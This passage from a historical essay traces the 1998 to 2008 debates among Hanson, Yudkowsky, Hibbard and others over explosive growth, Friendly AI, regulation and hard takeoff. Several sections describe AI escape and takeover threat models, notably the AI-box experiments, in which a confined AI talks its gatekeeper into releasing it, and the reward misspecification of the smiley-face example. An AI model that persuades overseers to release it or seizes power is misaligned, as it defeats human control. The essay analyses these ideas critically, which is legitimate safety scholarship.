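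But the calculation also assumes that everything else speeds up along with the thinking. If each new generation of chips requires a factory that takes a year to build, no doubling can take less than a year, however fast the researchers think. This is the better economic objection, and Hanson had published a general version of it three months earlier. Economists did not seriously try to measure r until after 2015.

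### Hanson's investment model

Some subscribers had begun to treat Hanson as someone who denied the singularity. On 27 September, Hanson (1998) told one of them, John Clark, that he had never said it would not happen, only that its supporters had not made clear what it was or offered a coherent argument for it. He predicted much faster growth himself, and in 1998 he reached that prediction in three different ways.

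Hanson's June 1998 paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, begins with the return investors want. For the economy to build more capital, people have to put off consumption, and they want a return for waiting. Hanson assumed that they discount the future by about 3% a year and ask for more if they expect to be richer later, so they want 5% when consumption per person grows at 2% a year. He also assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that investors keep half of what their projects yield, which makes the total return 10%. The other half goes to others, such as people who copy an invention.

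With population growing at 1.4% a year, Hanson's equations reduce to

growth of total output = s × (3% − 1.4%) / (0.5 − s)

where s is the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital. His estimate for 1995 was 34%, which gives growth of 3.4% a year. At 45% the formula gives about 14%, and at 49% about 78%. As s approaches a half, growth goes to infinity.

The economy therefore has two modes. In the slow mode, better technology mainly leads people to invest more, while in the fast mode it can raise the growth rate. Hanson estimated that s was at 13% of its critical value in 1750 and 68% in 1995. If the trend continued, s would reach that value around 2150. The date depends on how much of the return investors keep, which Hanson warned that nobody knew.

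Hanson doubted that any single invention could bring the fast mode much sooner. It would have to raise the return on the worst investment that anyone still makes, which means improving almost everything. Most inventions run into bottlenecks. If electricity cost almost nothing to produce, he argued, little would change at first, because customers pay mostly for transporting it. Cheap computers had a slower effect because few people understood both computers and the work they were meant to do. And if investors foresee an unusually profitable opportunity, they use up the extra profit racing to be first.

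This is a good answer to someone who expects faster chips alone to transform the world. It is less convincing against an AI that can do any job, because such a machine could replace the trained people who formed the bottleneck. Hanson saw this too, and in his post of 27 September he suggested that growth was limited by how fast the labour force could grow, and that AIs or uploads would remove the limit. He thought it might be worth formalising the argument with the usual growth models, and three days later he announced that he had done it.

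### Growth with machine workers

The 1998 announcement *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* introduced a model in which cheap machine workers raise economic growth about tenfold, even if none of them is smarter than a person.

In this model, computers gradually become cheaper and take over one type of job after another, so nobody invents AI on a particular day. The change can still be quick. In one version, Hanson supposed that people's advantage over computers is three times as great in a job three-quarters of the way up the scale as in a job a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

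A second version comes close to Yudkowsky's position. Hanson let technology improve with experience, so that a larger economy learns faster. In his equation, the exponent on human labour, which measures how much output depends on it, starts at 0.25. If machines take over a little of that work and the exponent falls to 0.241, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth no longer has a steady rate and keeps accelerating.

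Hanson set this version aside because he wanted conservative estimates. That was sensible, since a model so sensitive to the third decimal place is useless for forecasting. But it does produce an explosion from standard economic equations. As in the sum of doublings, whether growth explodes depends on whether the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The two men differed on the source of that feedback, which was the whole economy for Hanson and a machine's work on itself for Yudkowsky.

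### Growth as a sequence of modes

Hanson thought his strongest argument came from history. He announced it in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message to the list on 5 June. He wrote that the economy was doubling every 15 years and that within the next 50 years or so it might switch to a doubling time of between one month and four years. He published his investment paper, with its date of about 2150, in the same month.

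De Long had estimated world output back to a million years ago. People lived close to subsistence for most of that time, so he could estimate their output from the size of the population. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson extended the series to two million years, with 54 data points, and fitted it with a sequence of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. For comparison, he placed the growth of animal brains before these modes.

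| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If the next mode sped things up by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date was harder to estimate. Hanson compared how much the economy had grown during each mode. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next change was already overdue, but if it lasted for as many as the growth of brains, the change would come in about 2072. In his illustration, the transition first became noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy had grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

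He also tested the method by fitting it to the data up to 1900 and projecting growth over the twentieth century. Output actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model projected 22-fold growth, while a simpler one, a sum of four exponential curves, projected 35-fold. His preferred model had put the shift to industry about forty years too late, so he trusted its growth rates more than its dates.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that later took up the same question, credits Hanson with being the first to study output over such a long span, where others had used population. Still, two changes of mode are very few to generalise from, and brain growth is not economic growth. The record might also show continuous acceleration with no separate modes, a possibility that the blog Cold Takes raises in *a note on historical economic growth*. Hanson tried a smooth curve of this kind, but it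 fitted much worse, with an average error of 10% against 1.7% for separate modes, and it went to infinity in 2004. An earlier curve of the same type, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960, has the human population becoming infinite on 13 November 2026.

Finney found the pattern interesting but hard to believe without a model of why such changes should occur. Hanson agreed that a theory would add a lot of confidence, and this led him to the model of machine workers.

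The 6.3-year doubling time is another weak point, because the world economy had never doubled that fast. When a reader questioned it in March 2000, Hanson (2000) answered that the shift to industry was only half complete, and that halfway through, growth runs at half its final rate. If so, growth should have kept accelerating, but in 2008 he wrote that it had been fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, with little sign of a recent acceleration. Another forecast has failed, because its date has passed and growth has not reached the predicted rate. In the paper on machine workers, he reported that the historical trend gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years.

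Hanson became more cautious about the argument as its conclusion became more extreme. In the May 2000 version, he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a very dramatic change was likely within a century. By December, Hanson (2000) wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" a new growth mode, though its projected doubling time was now a matter of days.

### The 2008 article

Hanson combined the historical pattern with the idea of machine workers in an IEEE Spectrum article for a general audience. He wrote that if the next transition resembled the last two, growth would speed up 60 to 250 times, and an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in "a week to a month".

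These numbers do not agree. Fifteen years is about 5,480 days. Dividing by 60 gives 91 days and dividing by 250 gives 22, so the new doubling time should be between three weeks and three months. The published range fits a starting point of about six years much better, since 6.3 years divided by the same factors gives 9 to 38 days. Hanson had used a similar figure in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), where he wrote that industry was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. He may have carried the older result over into the article, though nothing in the article confirms this. Even then the figures would not quite match, because industry with a six-year doubling time is about 150 times faster than farming, not 60. The mistake makes the forecast about three times too fast, but it hardly affects the argument, since an economy that doubled every three months would still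 grow sixteenfold in a year.

Hanson also expected growth faster than any in history, and in his example it began within his readers' lifetimes. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about the cause. Hanson thought the best chance of machine intelligence within a century was to copy the brain without understanding it. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands, and then skilled labour, the one thing that had always been scarce, would become cheap. He wrote that his forecast did not depend on how fast the machines' intelligence improved, whereas Yudkowsky expected that improvement alone to drive the change.

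They also disagreed about speed, though less than their tone suggests. In Hanson's account, the economy would take about three years from the first noticeable change to reach a doubling time of one year, and would then grow perhaps a millionfold in the next two years. Yudkowsky had allowed between an hour and a year for the whole transition.

The lasting disagreement was about how concentrated power would become. Hanson imagined billions of machine workers with many owners, buying and selling, so that no single one mattered much. He mentioned in the article that a few people expected one machine to make a series of innovations by itself, unnoticed, within a week, and then take over the world. He thought this unlikely any time soon. Later that year he and Yudkowsky argued about it at length on Overcoming Bias.

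## The SL4 mailing list and the turn towards safety, 2000 to 2006

Soon after he helped to found the Singularity Institute in 2000, Yudkowsky started SL4, a mailing list where an argument could run for weeks. His earlier Singularitarians list had kept arguments short. A member could answer an article once and its writer could reply once, after which anyone with more to say had to return to the Extropians list or write a new article. These rules suited announcements but left too little room to work out a theory.

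SL4 stood for "shock level four", on a scale Yudkowsky had drawn up of how much future change a person could contemplate calmly. People at level 0 are comfortable with existing technology, those at level 2 with medical immortality and interplanetary travel, those at level 3 with nanotechnology and human-level AI, and those at level 4 with the singularity. The Foresight Institute told readers in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* that they had probably found their level if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones seemed flaky.

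The scale measures how comfortable people are with an idea, not whether they believe it. A former Singularitarian, commenting on a later LessWrong post, *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, said he could happily discuss the wildest scenario without expecting it to happen. In practice, though, a list for people at level four mostly attracts people who think level four is coming. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and wrote that it preferred advanced topics to going over the basics. A member who doubted that AI would take off suddenly could easily seem to be going over the basics, although the moderators let some long challenges run.

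Many members came from the Extropians. The two groups' chat rooms ran on the same machine, and according to SL4's chat page there was "considerable overlap" between the people in them. Participants included Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI, first at the company Webmind and then in the Novamente project. Bill Hibbard, who worked on computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin, also took part, as did Wei Dai, Michael Wilson and Carl Shulman. Shulman later worked for the institute.

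### From speed to Friendliness

Yudkowsky set up the institute, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to build a superintelligence quickly. In 2001 people could still think that speed and safety went together. That April, when the project was getting some publicity, Adrian Tymes used a different mailing list to urge Yudkowsky to publish his designs in full so that others could build from them. Tymes thought there was a small chance, a few per cent at best, that Yudkowsky's handling of the publicity would determine whether a singularity came with Friendly AI in 2005 to 2010 or with unfriendly AI in 2030 or later.

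In the nearly 300 pages of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out his first theory of how to make such a machine safe. He wanted the AI to have one top-level goal, Friendliness, and to derive all its other goals from it. The AI would treat whatever the programmers told it about Friendliness as evidence of what they were trying to describe, and would expect some of it to be wrong. It would also model the process that created it, so that it could judge which influences on its goals were valid and which were mistakes. To decide what Friendliness was, it would study human minds, separate what people share from what belongs to individual personalities, and work towards a form of altruism based on the shared part.

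This was much closer to what Bostrom had proposed in December 1998, when Yudkowsky called it exactly the wrong answer. Yudkowsky now accepted that the builders had to give the machine its aim. He still worried that they would get the aim wrong, and most of the design was meant to prevent that. Goertzel called the result the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

By 2003 Yudkowsky was calling it "confessedly incomplete". In June 2006 he told Hibbard that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a section that rederived a standard result. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other people's methods.

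His next attempt was a 2004 essay that he first called "Collective Volition" and later "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". He proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It should act only where those wishes agree. In one of his examples, a man wants a diamond that is in box B but wrongly believes it is in box A. He asks for box A, but the AI should give him box B because he would ask for it if he knew more.

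The AI now has to predict what better-informed people would decide, rather than find the right form of altruism. Yudkowsky came to regard the essay as obsolete almost as soon as it was published, because he had confused the question of how to start such an AI with the question of what kind of world would be pleasant to live in. An economist would also ask what happens when people's wishes conflict. Economists have known since Kenneth Arrow's work of 1951 that no voting rule can combine people's rankings of several options without breaking at least one of a few reasonable conditions. Yudkowsky hoped that people would disagree less as they learned more and grew closer, but nobody can check this without running the extrapolation.

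In a series of essays in 2008, Yudkowsky explained how he had changed his mind. He had first worked on safety as a fallback, in case there turned out to be no objective morality for a superintelligence to discover. As he tried to specify the fallback, he saw that few of the possible goals for a machine would leave people alive, and that a machine would have no reason to replace its goals with better ones. He concluded that with enough skill and money his younger self could have destroyed the world. He wrote the essays as lessons in clear thinking, with his younger self as a bad example, so they may make the change look neater than it was. But his messages from when it was happening show the same change. By 2003 he thought that no set of guidelines could make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

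### The AI-box experiments

Vinge had argued in 1993 that a confined superintelligence would persuade the people holding it to let it out. People kept telling Yudkowsky that they could refuse, so he offered to test them. He wanted to know whether a superintelligence could use text alone to change the mind of someone who had firmly resolved not to release it.

On 6 July, in *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced that he had completed two tests, playing the AI in both. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March, and David McFadzean, the manager of the Extropians list, did so in July. Each pair talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let the AI out, although Yudkowsky had offered to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept it in.

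The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and a minimum time. After the second test, Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules and said he had already followed the ones that applied to him. The gatekeeper had to release the AI knowingly, so tricking him into typing the words did not count. The AI player could not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for the agreed time and decide alone, but he could refuse for any reason or none.

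Neither player could reveal anything except the outcome, because Yudkowsky did not want readers of a transcript to say they would have answered differently. There are therefore no transcripts of his tests, though another member, Justin Corwin, ran his own and gave SL4 a partial transcript. Finney suggested that others question the gatekeeper in public before a test, so that everyone could see how committed he was.

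In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) described three later tests, for which people had offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He doubted that these gatekeepers really believed nothing could persuade them, but the money tempted him. He won the first test, reportedly against Shulman, and lost the other two. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

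He therefore won both games played for small stakes and one of the three played for serious money. Five games are too few to show that gatekeepers hold out more often when giving in costs them money. If the stakes made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the five games, he would still have won both small-stakes games three times in ten.

A single release refutes the claim that no person could be talked into letting the AI out, and if a human can do the persuading in two hours, a superintelligence presumably can too. But the secrecy makes it hard to know what happened. According to *About the AI Box Experiment*, a critical post on LessWrong, the tests establish only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message saying that they let the AI out. The gatekeepers also knew that nothing dangerous was in the box. Yudkowsky's two losses don't show that confinement works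 either, because the AI was played by a human. Yudkowsky himself reasonably called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### Hibbard's case for regulation

The longest argument on SL4 about government began on 9 May 2003 with *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), which complained above all that the institute ignored politics. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had written that any regulations Congress passed would be "completely unworkable", and that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard replied that the AIs' owners, not the researchers, would choose the AIs' values. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not $5,000 ones, and companies would have them pursue profit, while governments would have them pursue political and military power. He argued that only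 a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could make those owners protect everyone else.

His other three points were more technical. He objected that the guidelines left terms such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a company could define them to suit itself. He also objected that the AI could learn what Friendliness meant only after becoming superintelligent, and that nobody had specified what should guide its learning until then. Finally, he thought the theory put too much weight on Bayesian reasoning (adjusting beliefs according to how well they predict the evidence) and too little on learning from reward.

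Yudkowsky answered the next day. He agreed that the definitions were missing and that a finished theory would have to include how to teach the young AI, but conceded nothing on Bayesian reasoning. His main disagreement was about politics. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, so the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. In his view, anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values at all could find a fair set to give it. The people fighting over whose values it should have would be "fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because none of them knew how to make it follow any values.

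But Yudkowsky also wrote that people with enough computing power might produce an AI by brute force without understanding it. If so, the most advanced project might not have the brightest researchers, and his reason for doing without regulation no longer holds. Hibbard had the stronger argument on this point, but Yudkowsky was right that regulators could not enforce a solution that nobody had.

Goertzel thought much of the dispute depended on how fast the takeoff would be. A soft takeoff would leave time for regulation and careful peer review, but a hard one, based on a sudden insight into AI design, would not. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff and did not find that reassuring. Hibbard expected the first intelligent machines to take decades to arrive, and the singularity to take years or decades more, because a machine would need long experience to develop good judgement.

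On 26 May Hibbard divided opinion into three policies. One was prohibition, which he attributed to Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired in April 2000. Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could use these technologies without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He wanted people to stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. Hibbard thought this was impossible, since people would want the wealth AI created and someone would always build AI illegally.

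Hibbard attributed the second policy, AI without regulation, to the institute and most of SL4. He thought voters would not allow it, just as they would not allow unregulated nuclear power. That left regulation, which he called the best of a set of bad alternatives. He put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe close to 1, but did not show how he reached that estimate.

Yudkowsky then asked for one specific rule that would improve the odds, described in enough detail to enforce. He said every previous supporter of regulation had failed this challenge. Three days later Hibbard sent a draft, which would require any learning machine capable of more than about 10^15 operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial reward. Experts would first train the machine to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language.

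Hibbard proposed two ways to enforce this. Under the stricter one, only a government project could build such machines, while under the other, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors in their design teams. The designers would have to prove that their machines complied. Powerful chips would detect that they were part of a large cluster and stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of regulation and that his plan could not cover every case, such as Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStations.

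The limit was 25 times the speed of the large Japanese computer that Hibbard gave as an example, so in 2003 it would have affected almost nobody. He expected chips to stop improving at about 10^12 operations per second. By 2023, however, a single leading AI chip could do about 10^15 of the low-precision operations that AI uses, enough for his rule to cover it. The limit would have needed regular revision, but licences, inspections and controls on chips do not depend on the exact number.

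Yudkowsky thought the compulsory reward was a much worse idea, because an AI could satisfy it with a euphoria drug, or with "quintillions" of tiny mannequins that had the right facial expressions. The reward would appear to work until the AI was powerful enough to replace people. He said that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design, which was a specific rule of the kind he had just asked for. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom, friends and useful work. He did not see why it would settle for drugs or dolls, any more than he would replace his wife with a doll and a tape recording.

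The argument also turned to democracy. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress could not understand how little it knew, and that democracy's known faults would be fatal in a singularity. Samantha Atkins said that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Hibbard saw contempt for ordinary people in these remarks, which reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

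### Smiles and smiley faces

The dispute about happiness resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky used Hibbard's idea as an example of failure in a draft chapter on AI risk. He suggested that a superintelligence trained to produce smiles might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a machine clever enough to rule the world could surely tell a smiley face from a human being.

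Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell a smiley face from a human smile, but he was asking whether it would class the smiley face as good or bad. Suppose that the training examples are three human smiles marked "good" and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "bad", and that the machine is later shown its first smiley face. The examples fit both a rule that accepts only human smiles and one that accepts anything smile-shaped, and more computing power will not reveal which rule the trainers had in mind. The trainers have to supply that information themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that asking how they would have marked the examples had they known more or thought faster leads to Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

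Hibbard had by then revised his plan so that the machine would keep learning what counts as happiness, with human agreement as its reward. He expected it to learn the ordinary human consensus, and he was largely right, since present-day AI systems can tell that a smiley face is not a person. But Yudkowsky had already asked what would stop the machine from making tiny speakers that voiced agreement. Hibbard's answer shows that a machine can learn what people mean, but it leaves open Bostrom's 1998 question of whether the machine would be motivated to act on it.

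### A critic from outside

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in California, criticised the whole movement on his blog, Amor Mundi. He called its way of talking "superlative" because its members inflated real questions about technology into promises of superintelligence, immortality and limitless wealth. Under his post *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a reader who signed himself "Utilitarian" listed what he took Carrico's views to be. By this account, Carrico thought the movement ignored mainstream scepticism about AI, neglected politics and present-day problems, and resembled a religious cult. He also thought its members underestimated the role of ordinary companies, universities and governments in producing major technologies.

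Utilitarian agreed with much of this, including the last point, and said that some enthusiasts had made badly exaggerated predictions for years. But he rejected the comparison with religion as an argument, because one could say similar things about environmentalism or socialism, and the claims themselves would still need examining. Another reader, jimf, replied that the movement could not examine its own claims impartially. As evidence he recalled a 2004 message to SL4 in which Michael Wilson reproached himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI. It struck jimf that nobody on the list seemed to find this odd.

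He was quoting from memory and had no sympathy for the people involved, but the story suggests that some members took seriously the chance that one programmer could start an intelligence explosion by accident. Utilitarian, who was far more sympathetic to the institute than jimf was, thought the chance was close to zero. Carrico's remark about ordinary institutions has also held up well, since large companies built the most capable AI systems. Being built by large companies does not make those systems safe, which is why Hibbard was worried about AI.

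### Economics on SL4

Hibbard based his case on economic incentives, asking who would own the machines and what the owners stood to gain. He also compared the cost of a government project with a US economy of about $10 trillion and world spending on information technology of $3 trillion, and concluded that no outlaw group could match such a project.

Yudkowsky himself clearly stated the economic perspective, which he rejected. He wrote that Hibbard assumed, among other things, that AIs are "just new forces in existing society", arriving gradually as everyone's technology improves at about the same rate. He wrote that his own concern was with AIs that "go FOOM", the word he and Hanson would argue over five years later. He was willing to leave any other kind of AI to ordinary politics. To support his expectation of a hard takeoff, he referred Hibbard to the third part of *Levels of Organization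 in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter he had written for a book that Goertzel was co-editing.

Yudkowsky also used game theory to argue that conflicts of interest would not matter. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. He wrote that anyone who deeply understood the dilemma could find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation, and that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would understand it. Most economists would say that understanding the game leads players to betray each other if they meet only once and cannot enforce a promise. Cooperation usually needs repeated dealings, a contract, or an outside authority like the one Hibbard was proposing.

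Nobody in these exchanges analysed the speed of takeoff as Hanson had tried to in 1998. Goertzel had identified it as the main point of disagreement, but the others gave their expectations without estimating how much harder each improvement in AI would be than the last. They also said little about wages or prices, or about whether several AIs might trade with people and restrain one another. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, was still asking for the institute's argument. He understood the institute to claim that anyone who built an advanced AI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race, and wrote that he had found no clear logical argument for this anywhere.

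## The 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias: could one project outgrow the world economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky began blogging together on Overcoming Bias in November 2006. The group blog was about errors in reasoning and how to avoid them, and it had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that Bostrom directed at Oxford. In June 2008 they exchanged a few posts about the singularity, and in November and December they argued about it almost every day. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints these posts with some of the comments. Shulman wrote two guest posts, mostly in support of Yudkowsky, and the economist James Miller wrote one.

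In 1998 they had argued about explosive growth in general, but by 2008 the question was narrower. In *Setting the Stage*, on 18 November, Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on: machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, it would more likely than not appear within a century, and some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about how likely a single "hand-coded" AI was to go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. "Hand-coded" meant written by programmers rather than copied from a brain. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky commented on the post without correcting this or giving his own figure, but he generally wrote as though he thought the chance was well above 10%.

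### Optimisation and the record of past jumps

Yudkowsky's argument begins with what he called optimisation power, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. If you shuffle the parts of a car at random, you will almost never get anything that travels. A designer reliably produces such improbable arrangements, and natural selection does too, but much more slowly. One can measure the improbability in bits, with each extra bit halving the share of possibilities that are good enough. You would have to look at about a trillion random samples to find something with forty bits of optimisation.

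In *The First World Takeover*, Yudkowsky wrote that for billions of years the universe had no search process that could build on its own results. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did not pass this on to other stars. Then a molecule began to copy itself. Some of the copies had errors, a few of those copied themselves better, and improvements could accumulate. Yudkowsky considered the human brain a second such jump. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a new complex design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He argued that nobody could have predicted either jump by extending an earlier trend.

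Yudkowsky also separated what an optimiser improves from the optimiser itself. He placed a better wing or a better plough on the "object level". He placed sex and science on the "meta level", because sex changed how natural selection works and science changed how people think. But such changes have been rare, and the human brain has stayed much the same since before farming. An AI that understood its own program could redesign the part of itself that does the designing. He thought nothing since the first self-copying molecule was comparable to this.

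Hanson tested this as a theory of history in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*. He reasoned that if changes to the optimiser matter most, growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. Of the five dramatic events he counted in the fossil record, perhaps two fitted the second group and none fitted the first. The arrival of humans, farming and industry had each sped growth up by a similar factor, although only the arrival of humans had brought a new optimiser. Writing had appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry had needed networks of specialists, which were possible only once the economy was large and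 dense enough.

Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought to derive such predictions and doubted that anyone could read "capability" from fossils. For example, a new kind of wolf might use 10% more energy and hunt 20% better, which would result in fewer wolves. He also denied that the size of a change depended on its level. He argued that an object-level invention could have a huge effect by opening a new region to search, and that most of history consisted of such inventions because changes at other levels were so rare.

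Hanson had the better of this exchange. He told Yudkowsky that if his ideas did not connect with the historical record, he hoped they connected with other data. Yudkowsky had made his theory so flexible that the fossil record could not contradict it, which meant that history could not support it much either. Hanson's test was not strong, though, because it used about eight events, and his own sequence of growth modes did not explain why any of them had occurred.

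### Tested abstractions and causal models

The argument about fossils rested on a disagreement about method. Yudkowsky had accused Hanson of relying on surface analogies, and Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* with the example of a hammer. You need its length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but only need to notice that it is long and conducts electricity to know that you shouldn't hold it up in a thunderstorm. If you want to hang it on a wall as decoration, you look at its colour and texture. Hanson argued that none of these descriptions is deeper than the others, since each leaves out most of the hammer and should be judged by whether it keeps the right features for its purpose. For the arrival of machine minds, he wanted to use the descriptions that economists had developed to study innovation and growth, because thousands of researchers had tried them on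 many different cases over decades, while hardly anyone besides Yudkowsky had used the ones Yudkowsky invented.

Yudkowsky thought the right method depended on the problem. If you know exactly how every part behaves, you can calculate something that has never happened before, such as the path of the first moon rocket. For a project like many earlier ones, he thought planners should ask how long those took and ignore their own optimistic plans. But he thought a self-improving AI was too new for either method, and that the best one could do was look at the causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favored one side. He called this the "weak inside view".

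He again used the example of Moore's law, which human engineers had sustained with brains that ran at a constant speed. He was confident that progress would speed up if minds a million times faster took over the work, but this time he would not say by how much, and nothing in the record showed that it would happen.

This is a good reason to expect faster progress, but Hanson expected that too. They disagreed about whether one project could get through the whole change before anyone else caught up. Answering that requires at least rough numbers, which Yudkowsky said his method could not supply. Hanson's method gave numbers, but they came from economies in which people did all the thinking. He did not rely on them very heavily himself. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if his sequence of growth modes failed to continue, Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and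 a half.

Yudkowsky had written that economists treat inventions as something that scientists and engineers supply from inside a black box. Hanson and a reader pointed him to endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that tries to explain where new ideas come from. He retracted the remark and went to read about the theory.

### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky next argued that progress might come in jumps even with steady effort, because one improvement can lead to others. He called this a cascade. Farming produced surpluses, cities and debts, and these led to specialised professions and to writing. He guessed that something similar had separated humans from chimpanzees: an ability to understand others helped our ancestors understand themselves, which helped with language, and language brought politics, which rewarded wit. Natural selection need not have acted more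 strongly on them than on chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of abstract knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a whole family of problems easy. He expected projects with insights into intelligence to pull well ahead of those without them. Hanson agreed that such insights exist but thought that only a handful apply broadly and most help with just a few problems each, so he expected a project to make most of its progress in small steps.

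Yudkowsky then turned to cycles, in which a process feeds its output back in as input. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of further splittings each one causes is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006 with its fifty-seventh layer, and the neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes, whereas at a k of 0.9994 it would not have grown. Yudkowsky wrote that Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, which is enough for fourteen doublings, or an increase of about 16,000 times.

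For an AI, k would be the average number of new improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky's example of a low k was an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Suppose somebody runs it on its own code and it becomes 20% faster. In the same time it can now search for 20% more improvements, which adds another 4%, and then 0.8%:

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25

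So it ends up 25% faster and stops there. A more interesting case was Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko solved problems using rules of thumb, which it could also use to change its own rules, including the rules for changing rules. It designed fleets that won a championship in a space-war game, but its self-improvement stalled even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought this was because it had no insight and was mostly searching blindly.

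He acknowledged that all his cases were therefore failures. He argued that a system that understood AI about as well as a human researcher would be past the threshold. He used "recursion" to mean a loop in which a mind improves the abilities it uses to make improvements. He thought a self-improving AI would either barely improve or improve explosively, because only a narrow range of conditions would produce a smooth rise in between.

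That range is wider than it sounds. Suppose a system's rate of improvement, in per cent per day, is proportional to its ability raised to some power b. Growth is perfectly steady only if b is zero, but it would also look like a smooth takeoff to the people living through it if b were 0.1 or −0.1. By the time the system was a thousand times as able, its doubling time would only have halved in the first case and doubled in the second. If b were 0.5, growth would be about thirty times faster by that point, which they would call an explosion.

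An obvious objection is that each improvement might be far harder than the last. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had worked on our ancestors with roughly constant strength, and that each further step towards human intelligence does not seem to have taken exponentially longer. This is some evidence, but it comes from a single lineage whose intelligence nobody measured. It also concerns a blind process that improved brains from outside, and it stops at the human level, where the explosion is supposed to begin.

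### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the November debate with *Fund UberTool?*, which describes an imaginary company that has found a set of tools that can all help improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation to build the next, and enter the wider market only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools had always helped improve other tools, he wrote, but these bursts of improvement usually ended quickly, and no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

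The next day Hanson suggested Douglas Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computers. He understood this idea long before most others and had a skilled team. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing today's software would have saved them. He argued that a tool becomes effective through thousands of small insights, which accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool was implausible, anyone should believe that a small team of AIs could do the same thing.

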